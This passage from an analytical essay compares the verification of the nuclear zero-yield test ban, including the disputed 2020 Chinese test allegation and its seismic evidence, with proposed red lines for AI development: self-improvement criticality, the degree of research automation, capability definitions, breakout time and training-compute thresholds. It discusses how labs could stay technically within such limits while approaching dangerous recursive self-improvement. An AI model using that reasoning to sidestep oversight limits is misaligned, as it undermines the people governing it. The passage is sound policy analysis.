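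The model's estimates were off by 12.4 percent on average for yields between 1 gram and 100 kilograms of TNT, even with measurements taken a month to a year after the test. The model could also classify yields as above or below a chosen limit. With a 1-kilogram limit, it was right more than 95 percent of the time for yields 100 grams above or below the limit. Errors were more common with a 10-kilogram limit, where it wrongly flagged 13 percent of 9-kilogram tests as violations and missed 2 percent of 13-kilogram tests.

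These results come from simulated experiments with simplified geometry, and a real vessel might be harder to measure. They also concern yield, while the zero-yield standard is about criticality. Gamma rays from the debris show how many fissions took place but not whether the chain reaction was growing. Von Hippel's near-critical example reaches ten billion fissions because a neutron burst starts hundreds of millions of short chains. A barely supercritical experiment that began with a single fission could reach a similar total after about 23 e-foldings. The debris from the two experiments would look much the same, although only the supercritical one is forbidden.

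De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues say that no subcritical experiment can produce a yield above a few tens of grams of TNT equivalent, so a larger yield is unambiguous. A typical subcritical yield is around 0.1 milligrams. Between these figures, inspectors would need to know more about the experiment to tell whether it was subcritical. Most of the Los Alamos safety experiments had yields in this range, so this method alone could not have shown which were lawful. It would have shown that the largest, at about 180 grams, was not subcritical.

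Drawing the line at criticality now seems a greater disadvantage, because an inspector can measure energy more easily than criticality. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that their method could support a future agreement based on a yield limit. States could check compliance with such a limit, but they would have to negotiate the number again, and any limit high enough to measure clearly would permit some supercritical experiments.

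An observer who measured radiation during the shot could determine directly whether it went critical by recording whether the chain reaction grew or died away. But American scientists plan to use that same signal to study how plutonium compresses, so a foreign observer with a full recording could learn the same things. Measurements after the shot would disclose less, though a host might still regard the exact yield as secret. A sealed instrument could protect that figure by displaying only whether the yield exceeded the limit, provided both sides trust that nobody has tampered with it.

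Neutrino detectors might avoid these secrets because they could stand well away from the experiment. Fission fragments release neutrinos in huge numbers, and neutrinos pass through rock and steel. Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, calculated how large the detector would have to be. If it recorded no neutrinos in the ten seconds after an explosion, its operators could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any yield that should have produced at least three detections on average. When the average is three, the chance of recording none is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

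Neutrinos interact so rarely that ruling out even a kilogram of fission yield would take a detector with more than about 500,000 tons of active material. The largest suitable detector under construction, Hyper-Kamiokande, will have less than 200,000. Neutrino detection is therefore useless for checking subcritical experiments, but it could work for large chemical explosions, including ones about as large as the September 2026 shot. A ten-ton detector about 10 metres from a ten-ton explosion could show that fission supplied no more than a tenth of the energy. This would at least help a state that runs an experiment meant to detect nuclear tests convince its rivals that the explosion wasn't nuclear.

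These methods apply only to experiments the host declares. A state could let inspectors measure one vessel and carry out a forbidden experiment in another tunnel. It could also show them a vessel from a different experiment, unless they had marked the right one beforehand. American crews entomb the vessel after an experiment, so they would have to leave it accessible until inspectors had finished. Declared experiments would still be worth checking, because they cause much of the suspicion and because a state that cheated elsewhere would need a second, secret set of facilities.

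### Offers of access

Rivals have accepted measurements at explosions before. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union ratified in 1990, required them to share data on non-military explosions. For explosions near the permitted limit, it allowed inspectors to bring instruments such as a local seismic network and electrical equipment for measuring yield. But that limit was 150 kilotons, and the inspectors did not need to examine how a tiny amount of plutonium behaved under compression.

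In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, told a CTBTO science conference that the United States was open to reciprocal observation. States would bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that the experiments complied with the test-ban treaty. NNSA let independent researchers visit its Nevada tunnels that November, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New confidence-building measures can reduce tensions around subcritical tests* (2024). A tour can show visitors the equipment and make a secret programme seem less mysterious, but it cannot show whether a past experiment went supercritical.

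Russia and China had already attached conditions to access. In 2020 von Hippel reported that Russia would not open its test site at Novaya Zemlya until the United States ratified the treaty. Russia has since revoked its own ratification, which makes it harder to base a deal on that condition. China had once been more open, and physicists from Los Alamos visited its Lop Nor test site ten times between 1990 and 2001. Chinese scientists were supposed to make return visits, but when their delegation arrived in the United States, the Department of Energy refused to let it see the Nevada site and sent it to briefings at Livermore instead. After that, von Hippel says, China was not interested in transparency unless the United States went first. Neither Russia nor China is known to have accepted Hruby's offer.

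## The allegations of low-yield tests by Russia and China

American officials have suspected Russia and China of very small nuclear tests since the 1990s. In 2019 they began to accuse Russia openly, and in February 2026 they accused China of an explosion on a specific date. Both governments deny testing. No published evidence settles any of these allegations, so they are the hardest cases for the premise that rivals can tell whether an activity is permitted.

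### From suspicion to assessment

The early claims were tentative, and at least one was wrong. In 1997 American officials suspected a Russian test, but the event turned out to be an earthquake, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute. Two years later the Cox Committee, a congressional investigation of China, wrote that tests for new Chinese thermonuclear warheads "may be continuing" at the Lop Nur test site. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) cites this as an early warning, although the committee only raised the possibility.

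The Defense Intelligence Agency made two stronger statements in 2019. On 29 May its director, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its moratorium in a way that meets the zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia had actually tested, he would say only that it had the capability. On 13 June the agency dropped the "probably" and stated that the American government "has assessed that Russia has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield". The agency gave no dates or yields either time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its analysts had learned something new in those two weeks or its officials had decided to speak more boldly.

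Rebeccah Heinrichs, who interviewed Ashley in May 2019, did not make this distinction when she recalled the occasion in February 2026. In the event transcript, Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), she described the announcement in the words of the June statement.

Moscow categorically denied the charge. *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, adds that the treaty organisation confirmed Russia's compliance. The organisation's network cannot confirm this, because it cannot detect a yield as small as a kilogram.

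The State Department also reports to Congress each year on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. It expressed concerns about China's testing in August 2019 and used stronger language in 2020, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Officials wrote that Russian experiments since 1996 had created nuclear yield. They also pointed to China's extensive digging at Lop Nur, its use of chambers to contain explosions, and its apparent preparations to use the site all year. The United States also digs tunnels and detonates plutonium experiments in steel vessels, so these signs are consistent with both lawful and forbidden work.

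China's foreign ministry replied that the country remained committed to the treaty, Kimball reported in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (2020). In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists complained about the lack of proof. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (April 2025), which seems to be the latest published edition, repeated the charge against Russia but did not mention supercritical testing in China, according to The War Zone. Ten months later, the department accused China of a test that would have taken place nearly six years earlier.

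### The order to test "on an equal basis"

In between, on 29 October 2025, President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis". The process would begin immediately, according to the text that the Deep Cuts Commission reproduces. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Pentagon.)

It was unclear what Trump had ordered. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that it does so all the time in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, and later remarks by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up.

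Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any explosive test, gave the mildest interpretation of the order. He told Fox News on 2 November that the tests under discussion were "system tests" and "noncritical explosions". The United States already does both, so on that account the order changed little. According to NPEC, an American nonproliferation research centre, Wright has also argued that tests without nuclear yield are sufficient.

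Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, read the order differently in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026. The American delegation circulated the text as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. DiNanno said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria, and he described the Russian ones as supercritical. If those tests are the basis, matching them means exceeding zero yield. At the Hudson Institute on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, ruled out a return to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere. He told his audience to look to China or Russia for the standard, but said the president had probably not yet decided what to do.

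How much testing an "equal basis" permits therefore depends on what Russia and China are doing, and the American public knows about that mainly from the officials who would benefit from a reading that allows more testing.

### What the United States says happened in June 2020

DiNanno's speech contained the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He said that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". The only date he gave was 22 June 2020, for a test that he said produced yield. He also said that the Chinese military had used decoupling to hide its tests because it knew that they broke test ban commitments.

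Yeaw did not say that the June 2020 test had a yield of hundreds of tons. When a reporter asked him about this, he answered that he had no more information on the larger tests. NPEC's summary of the debate, which is sceptical about the need for new American tests, does not make this distinction. It says that the administration has presented evidence of a Chinese test in 2020 "at a yield of hundreds of tons".

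Yeaw released the first details. He said a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from near Lop Nur at 9:18 Greenwich time. He had examined the data himself and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He thought it looked like neither an earthquake nor mine blasting. He declined to say whether the American conclusion also relied on other intelligence.

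He said the yield was impossible to determine because a cavity might have weakened the signal by a factor of 20, 40 or more. By "yield-producing" he meant only that k had exceeded 1, so even a hydronuclear experiment would qualify. He has also mentioned a nuclear yield of 10 tons, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. That figure is close to the estimate for an explosion in hard rock with no cavity around it. With a cavity, the same signal could come from a test of the size that China had allegedly prepared for.

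Later in the month, CNN reported American intelligence about the event and China's aims. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), the intelligence included a warning that China might eventually have technical capabilities that neither the United States nor Russia has. That would give China a motive to test, but it is not further evidence of an explosion.

### The replies

Beijing first called the allegations "outright lies" and an excuse for the United States to restart its own testing (AFP's *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests* (2026)). On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, instead cited the treaty organisation's monitoring network, which he said had detected nothing like a nuclear test. He argued that this "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Li Song Firmly Refutes U.S. Accusation*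 (2026)).

He was drawing on *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), issued on the day of DiNanno's speech. Floyd said that the network had found no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time and that closer analysis had not changed this. But he also gave the network's threshold as about 500 tonnes, and a test of a few hundred tonnes could fall below it.

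After Yeaw named the minute and the station, Floyd issued a second statement, saying that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below its threshold, and nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, presents the two statements together. They are compatible, but only the first sounds as if it clears China. Li had treated the lack of a finding as proof of China's innocence.

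Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov supported China, saying that "neither Russia nor China has conducted any nuclear tests", according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*.

### What the seismic record can and can't show

Independent seismologists have been more cautious than either government. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* that he had looked at public seismic data before the United States gave a time and found no sign of a test near Lop Nur. Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, examined the event after Yeaw's talk. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said that the ratio between different types of seismic wave fits an explosion. An explosion mainly produces compression waves, while an earthquake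 also produces strong sideways shaking. But the signal was weak and only one station recorded it, so he thought a natural event was still possible.

Reasonable people can still disagree widely after seeing evidence of this strength. In a hypothetical case where explosions produce such a ratio four times as often as small earthquakes do, an analyst who put the chance of an explosion at 10 percent beforehand should raise it to about 31 percent. One who began at 50 percent, perhaps because of secret intelligence, should raise it to 80 percent. Neither has made a mistake, and more argument about the same recording won't bring their estimates closer.

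The location also fits the accusation poorly. Yeaw placed the explosion "right near" the test site, but Floyd's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* explains that a pair of jolts can come from an explosion and the later collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes alone. A collapse happens where the explosion was, but the coordinates of the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If the coordinates are accurate, they rule out an explosion followed by a collapse.

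The location estimates may be too rough to take literally. A lone station has to judge direction from how the waves cross its sensors, and Makanchi is some 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. At that distance, a directional error of five degrees shifts the estimated location by about 63 kilometres, and one of eight degrees by about 100. Errors of this size may not be unusual for such a faint signal.

The accusation was still unconfirmed six months later. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth, August 2026), a study from a German foreign-policy institute, discusses what would follow "if" it were confirmed. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links a decoupling experiment in Nevada that September to the allegation against China. The experiment can show how a muffled explosion registers on a seismometer, but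 it can't make up for the fact that only one station recorded the June 2020 event.

### Cheating, a different reading, or a mistake

There are at least three ways to explain the accusations, and the explanation for Russia need not be the one for China.

The United States accuses China of deliberate cheating. China has a plausible motive. It has little test data compared with the United States, and its arsenal, which was in the low 200s as late as 2019, is expected to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told NPR that China might want to test designs for weapons such as hypersonic missiles. Yeaw said that he did not know what China was gaining, but that states don't take such risks without expecting a significant gain. His argument is weaker because it assumes that China took the risk, which is what he needs to show.

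The best physical evidence of cheating would be an underground cavity large enough to muffle an explosion of hundreds of tons. A laboratory doesn't need one for a hydronuclear experiment, because the monitoring network cannot detect a yield of a kilogram. If inspectors or satellites found such a cavity, it would be hard to explain except as preparation to hide a test. Radioactive xenon traced to a suspected test tunnel would also be strong evidence, as would an intercepted order to conceal an explosion. DiNanno's claim that the Chinese military knew it was breaking its commitments suggests that the United States may have something like such an order, but it has not published it.

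A second possibility is that Russia or China conducts tiny supercritical experiments and does not count them as explosions. Lewis thinks both may read the treaty this way because it does not define "explosion". Yeaw unintentionally supported this when he said that some people used to call hydronuclear experiments "nonexplosive chain reactions" and that the Russians had a very long history with them. The main objection in Russia's case is that its negotiator said only "purely chemical" experiments are allowed. In China's case, it is DiNanno's claim, if true, that the military knew its tests were forbidden.

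The denials do not exclude this explanation, because a government that does not regard a hydronuclear experiment as a nuclear test can sincerely say that it has conducted no nuclear tests. A more precise question is whether k has exceeded 1 in any experiment with chemical explosives and nuclear material since 1996. An answer that such experiments are permitted would favour this explanation, as would evidence that all the experiments had yields of a few kilograms or less and that nobody had tried to muffle them. A clear "no" would exclude this explanation and leave only cheating or a mistake.

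Yields in the hundreds of tons are too large for this excuse, but Panda suggests another innocent explanation. China might be checking that a warhead won't go off in an accident, and setting the "designated yield" high in case the test goes wrong. American safety tests in the 1950s overran by similar amounts. If Panda's guess is right, the most alarming part of the accusation concerns safety work. Such tests would still be forbidden if they went supercritical, and outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish them from the development of a new weapon.

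The third explanation is that American analysts have misread the evidence. They misread evidence in 1997, and much of what they cite about Lop Nur is compatible with subcritical experiments. Such activity is normal for states that keep their test sites open. Bugos and Masterson (2021) noted in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* that France is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to have formally closed its own.

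The most useful measurement of the 2020 event would be its depth, because many earthquakes start several kilometres down, far below any tunnel. Seismometers near Lop Nur could also locate the event much more precisely than a station 720 kilometres away. China could strengthen its denial by releasing any such recordings it has. A shallow source directly beneath a test tunnel would support Yeaw's claim, while a deep source, a location far from any tunnel, or other small earthquakes nearby with similar waves would suggest that the claim is mistaken.

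The public evidence does not establish that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020. Dando's wave ratios are a real reason for suspicion, but the location and the second jolt count somewhat against the American account. The case against Russia is harder to judge because the United States has never publicly identified an event that others could examine. Believing the accusation means trusting intelligence agencies, which may be right and may have good reasons for secrecy.

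### How an accusation weakens the ban

Each state observes a testing moratorium on condition that the others do. No state can see the others' smallest experiments, so in practice its restraint depends on whether it believes they are complying. A government can lose that belief because of a real violation, a misread seismogram or an official who wants to resume testing, and in each case it will conclude that it is free to test as well.

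Yeaw made this argument openly, reviving the 1999 complaint that zero yield would put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" and saying that this was now happening. If a state can learn something useful from tests too small to detect, he said, the treaty becomes "basically a fig leaf". On the same day he indicated that the United States was ready for low-yield tests of its own (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). In August he told a military conference in Omaha that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests (Defense Daily, *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*). The evidence for that suspicion had not improved since February.

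The next steps are easy to foresee because other governments have said how they would respond. In November Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, promised "adequate and proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested (Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*). Floyd warned in his Kommersant interview of a "domino effect" that might get out of control, with some states testing for the first time. Lewis doubts that the tests would stay small, because he sees no natural stopping point once several countries are testing. A magnitude 2.75 tremor whose cause is unknown, and may never be known, could contribute to a return to full-scale testing.

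A journalist at the Hudson event noted that the United States has tested far more often than China and asked whether it would do better to press China to stop. Yeaw replied that publishing the evidence was an attempt to do so. He added that the United States had sent cables to Moscow and Beijing and that future talks might cover ways to verify compliance. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wanted technical talks on voluntary measures to detect and deter very low-yield tests. He said new American tests were unnecessary and likely to lead other nuclear powers to test in turn.

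If the treaty were in force, an on-site inspection might be more likely to find evidence here than in most hydronuclear cases, because the United States has named a time and an approximate place and alleges an explosion that may have been large enough to leave a cavity. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, which cannot enter into force until both do.

### The case that the norm has held

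Even so, by mid-November 2026 the United States had not carried out the explosive test some people had expected from Trump's order a year earlier. Russia had not claimed that the order released it from its own moratorium. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the order a direct threat to the moratorium but said Russia still observed it, according to RT's *Захарова: заявление Трампа о ядерных испытаниях — угроза мораторию* (2026). By Panda's count, the world was already in its longest period without a nuclear test since the first one in 1945 as of February 2026.

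The accusations provide some evidence of the norm's strength. None of the three governments claims a general right to test. Russia and China deny the alleged tests, and China urges the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium. American officials justify their own preparations by saying that others broke the rule first. If DiNanno is right that China hid its explosions, China thought that being caught would hurt its interests.

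The long period without a nuclear test is measured from the last test that was announced or detected, which was in North Korea. If Russia or China has been conducting hydronuclear experiments, the record of compliance with zero yield ended long ago, and nobody outside those countries can say when. The ban on large explosions, which matter most for developing new strategic weapons, has demonstrably lasted. Monitoring stations cannot reliably detect explosions below a few hundred tons, or below a lower threshold where stations are close together, so each government has to decide how far it trusts the others to comply. Since October 2025, the United States has said that it does not trust Russia and China to do so.

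## Where a forbidden line for AI development could be drawn

American, Russian and Chinese physicists would agree that the dispute over secret nuclear tests is about whether a chain reaction in some tunnel went supercritical. The first premise requires a line in AI development that rivals would all interpret the same way. Existing proposals draw the line at an event (AI beginning to improve itself), a level of capability, an amount of training compute or certain types of research. None of these has a physical basis like that of the zero-yield standard.

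### Whether AI has a critical point

Self-improvement is the closest AI equivalent to nuclear criticality. Suppose each improvement to an AI system makes it a better researcher, so that it finds k more improvements of the same size. If k stays below 1, each improvement people make leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, including the original, as in a subcritical assembly, and progress dies out when people stop contributing. If k stays above 1, progress continues without them and speeds up.

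*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the nuclear term "criticality" to a mathematical model of the feedback in AI self-improvement. On its scale, current AI is at 0 and the limit of today's research methods is at 1, and progress gets harder as AI approaches 1. The modeller chooses separately where on the scale AI matches people and where it far surpasses them. In such a model, AI could reach a dangerous level gradually without any feedback, or feedback could speed up progress for a while and then fade.

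A bomb explodes less than a microsecond after supercritical growth begins. A generation of AI systems takes months, and k may change from one generation to the next as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Physicists can also calculate k for a device in advance, because they have measured how neutrons behave in plutonium. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI research, where k would depend on the chips, the data and the people still involved. So even if AI has a critical point, a laboratory could not show its rivals that it was below that point.

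### AI research without people

*Superintelligence Strategy* nevertheless uses an event of this kind, the start of fully autonomous AI research, as the main trigger for sabotage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, calls this "intelligence recursion" the most plausible path to AI dominance. A line drawn here is close to the danger and does not restrict ordinary AI products.

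A laboratory can reach the speed that rivals fear without fully automating its research. In a simplified case where AI does a share f of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job takes 1 − f of the original time, so research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. It is twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when AI does 90 percent. A laboratory could therefore reach the tenfold speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' example with people still doing a tenth of the work, and it could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous.

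The speed rises smoothly with f, so no value between 0 and 100 percent stands out as a place to draw the line. If negotiators chose 90 percent, they would have to agree on how to measure f. A laboratory could count hours, tasks or decisions and get three different answers.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave similar warnings and were divided on whether red lines would work at all. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". Compiler optimisation, the routine work of making code run faster, was raised as an example that blurs what counts as self-improvement. A former researcher at a leading laboratory still saw a use for crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

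MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also identifies unclear red lines as one of the flaws in the deterrence proposal. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.) Unclear lines are a bigger problem under deterrence than under a treaty, because the same party interprets the line and carries out the sabotage.

American politicians have begun to propose legal limits on AI self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers a delay. On 30 November 2026 he proposed legislation that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls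 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

A waiting period avoids the question of how autonomous the research is. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Amodei's rule would lengthen the time between generations without limiting k, so it would slow a recursion but not prevent one. Lawmakers would still have to define which models count as powerful.

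The United States and China have not agreed on a line. In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". But according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers take the term to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An American official might think Zhipu is announcing a forbidden intelligence explosion, although the company may mean something more modest.

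Presidents Trump and Xi met that month, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". American officials described only one concrete point, that people should stay involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this point appears in no written statement from the talks. The nuclear powers also did not write down their understanding of zero yield, and people still dispute who accepted it.

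### What a system can do

A line based on capability would apply to dangerous systems however people built them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

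A less apocalyptic definition can also be read in different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence in the United States, and it is still in committee. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Standard's news report, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, says the bill covers AI that surpasses people in most fields. A system that equalled people in many fields but surpassed them in few would meet the first description but not the second. Rival governments would have stronger reasons than a journalist to choose the reading that suited them.

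Better tests would help only partly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals and find that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a prompt can change a system's score considerably. They also cite an argument that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably won't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can may still be no use to a novice with a laboratory.

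Timing is also a problem, because evaluators can test a system only after someone has trained it. Weapon designers had the same problem with the safety tests of the 1950s. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do.

Governments could instead draw the line using breakout time, which is how long a rival would need to get from permitted activity to a dangerous system. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this idea when they chose limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium that would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. The best argument for breakout time is that it measures what rivals most need to know, which is whether they could respond in time.

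Engineers can estimate the breakout time for uranium from the number of centrifuges and the output of each. To estimate it for AI, they would need to know how much training a dangerous system takes. Suppose a state breaks its promises and uses a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, each rated at 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that speed. It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, 10²⁷ in about eight months and 10²⁸ in more than six years. Any of these might be the breakout time, because nobody knows which run, if any, would produce a dangerous system.

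A state can also get closer to breakout without doing anything, for example when a scientist elsewhere publishes a better training method. Breakout time may therefore help negotiators choose other limits, but it would be a poor test of who broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered lengthening breakout time by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They concluded that this was not clearly justified, since it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

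### Training compute

That leaves training compute, which Scher and colleagues call "an available proxy". Their draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI system's parameters, and counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. *Article IV* of a sister draft, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds.

| Training run | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
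|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that has already been trained | Banned |

The limit on further training deals mainly with models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using these models but may be able to prevent large modifications.

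A state that wants to respect a compute limit can easily do so, which is an advantage over limiting nuclear yield. A modest error in estimating a chain reaction's growth rate can make the yield far larger than expected, but a developer who misjudges a data centre's speed by 20 percent misjudges the compute used by the same 20 percent, and can stop the run.

The compute threshold at which a ban on AI training begins is arbitrary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and the four that specify a threshold differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The nuclear powers were even further apart on permitted test yields in 1995, and they ended the bargaining by choosing zero. AI negotiators can't do that without banning all training. Scher and colleagues use the 1974 test limit of 150 kilotons as their precedent, since the parties simply had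 to agree on that number too.

A compute limit can also miss dangerous systems. Developers can get better answers from an existing model by letting it work longer on each problem. This changes no parameters, so it isn't training under the draft, however much computing it uses. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether compute thresholds should count such use. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that running existing models did not yet seem likely to advance superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and Amodei's waiting period is based on the assumption that new models can help build their successors.

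If dangerous systems already exist, limits on training come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime based on the same draft and concludes that governments would then also have to monitor how people run AI systems. They would have to supervise even small clusters of chips that could run a dangerous model.

### Why the compute line drifts

Even a well-chosen compute limit would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve what would take 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP today. The table shows this equivalent compute for the estimated rate and for one twice as high.

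| Years from now | Today's equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP, if g = 3 | The same, if g = 6 | FLOP needed to do the work of 10²⁴ today, if g = 3 | The same, if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer who obeys the ban can, after five years, train systems that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If it improves sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above every ban in the comparison of eight proposals. The draft's limit leaves little room for such gains, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times the limit. With threefold annual progress, a lawful run could match it after about 15 months.

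The parties could lower the limit each year to compensate. But after five years at the threefold rate, work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 4.1 × 10²¹, below the level at which monitoring begins. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could do it in about three days at full speed. At the sixfold rate it would take a little over two hours. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

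They restrict research because, if better methods cause the drift, the agreement has to slow the discovery of better methods. Progress can also come in jumps. The researchers who estimated the threefold trend also credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving on its own. Inspectors might get little warning of a future jump of that size. An entirely different approach to AI, if someone got it to work, might need far less compute than current methods do.

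The threefold rate comes from years in which companies could train models as large as they could afford. It would probably fall under a cap, as Finke expects, because researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest systems. But it would have to fall a long way to solve the problem. Even at a gain of 50 percent a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would match a run of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

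Someone would also have to decide how fast the drift is. If one state estimated it at threefold a year and another at sixfold, their estimates would differ by a factor of 32 after five years, and each state would have some evidence. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have the parties meet at least yearly to revise the threshold, and two researchers they cite would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The Sanders-Casar bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would have a new cabinet secretary adjust it yearly.

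In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. Either government could therefore block a revision while its own laboratories benefited from the old limit. The zero-yield line has never needed such revisions, because better computers and lasers do not change the point at which a chain reaction starts to grow.

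### The type of research

Both drafts try to stop the drift by listing kinds of research that the parties must restrict. A technical body would sort this research into work that governments may allow under monitoring and work that they must ban. The list in *Article VIII* of the sister draft is broader.

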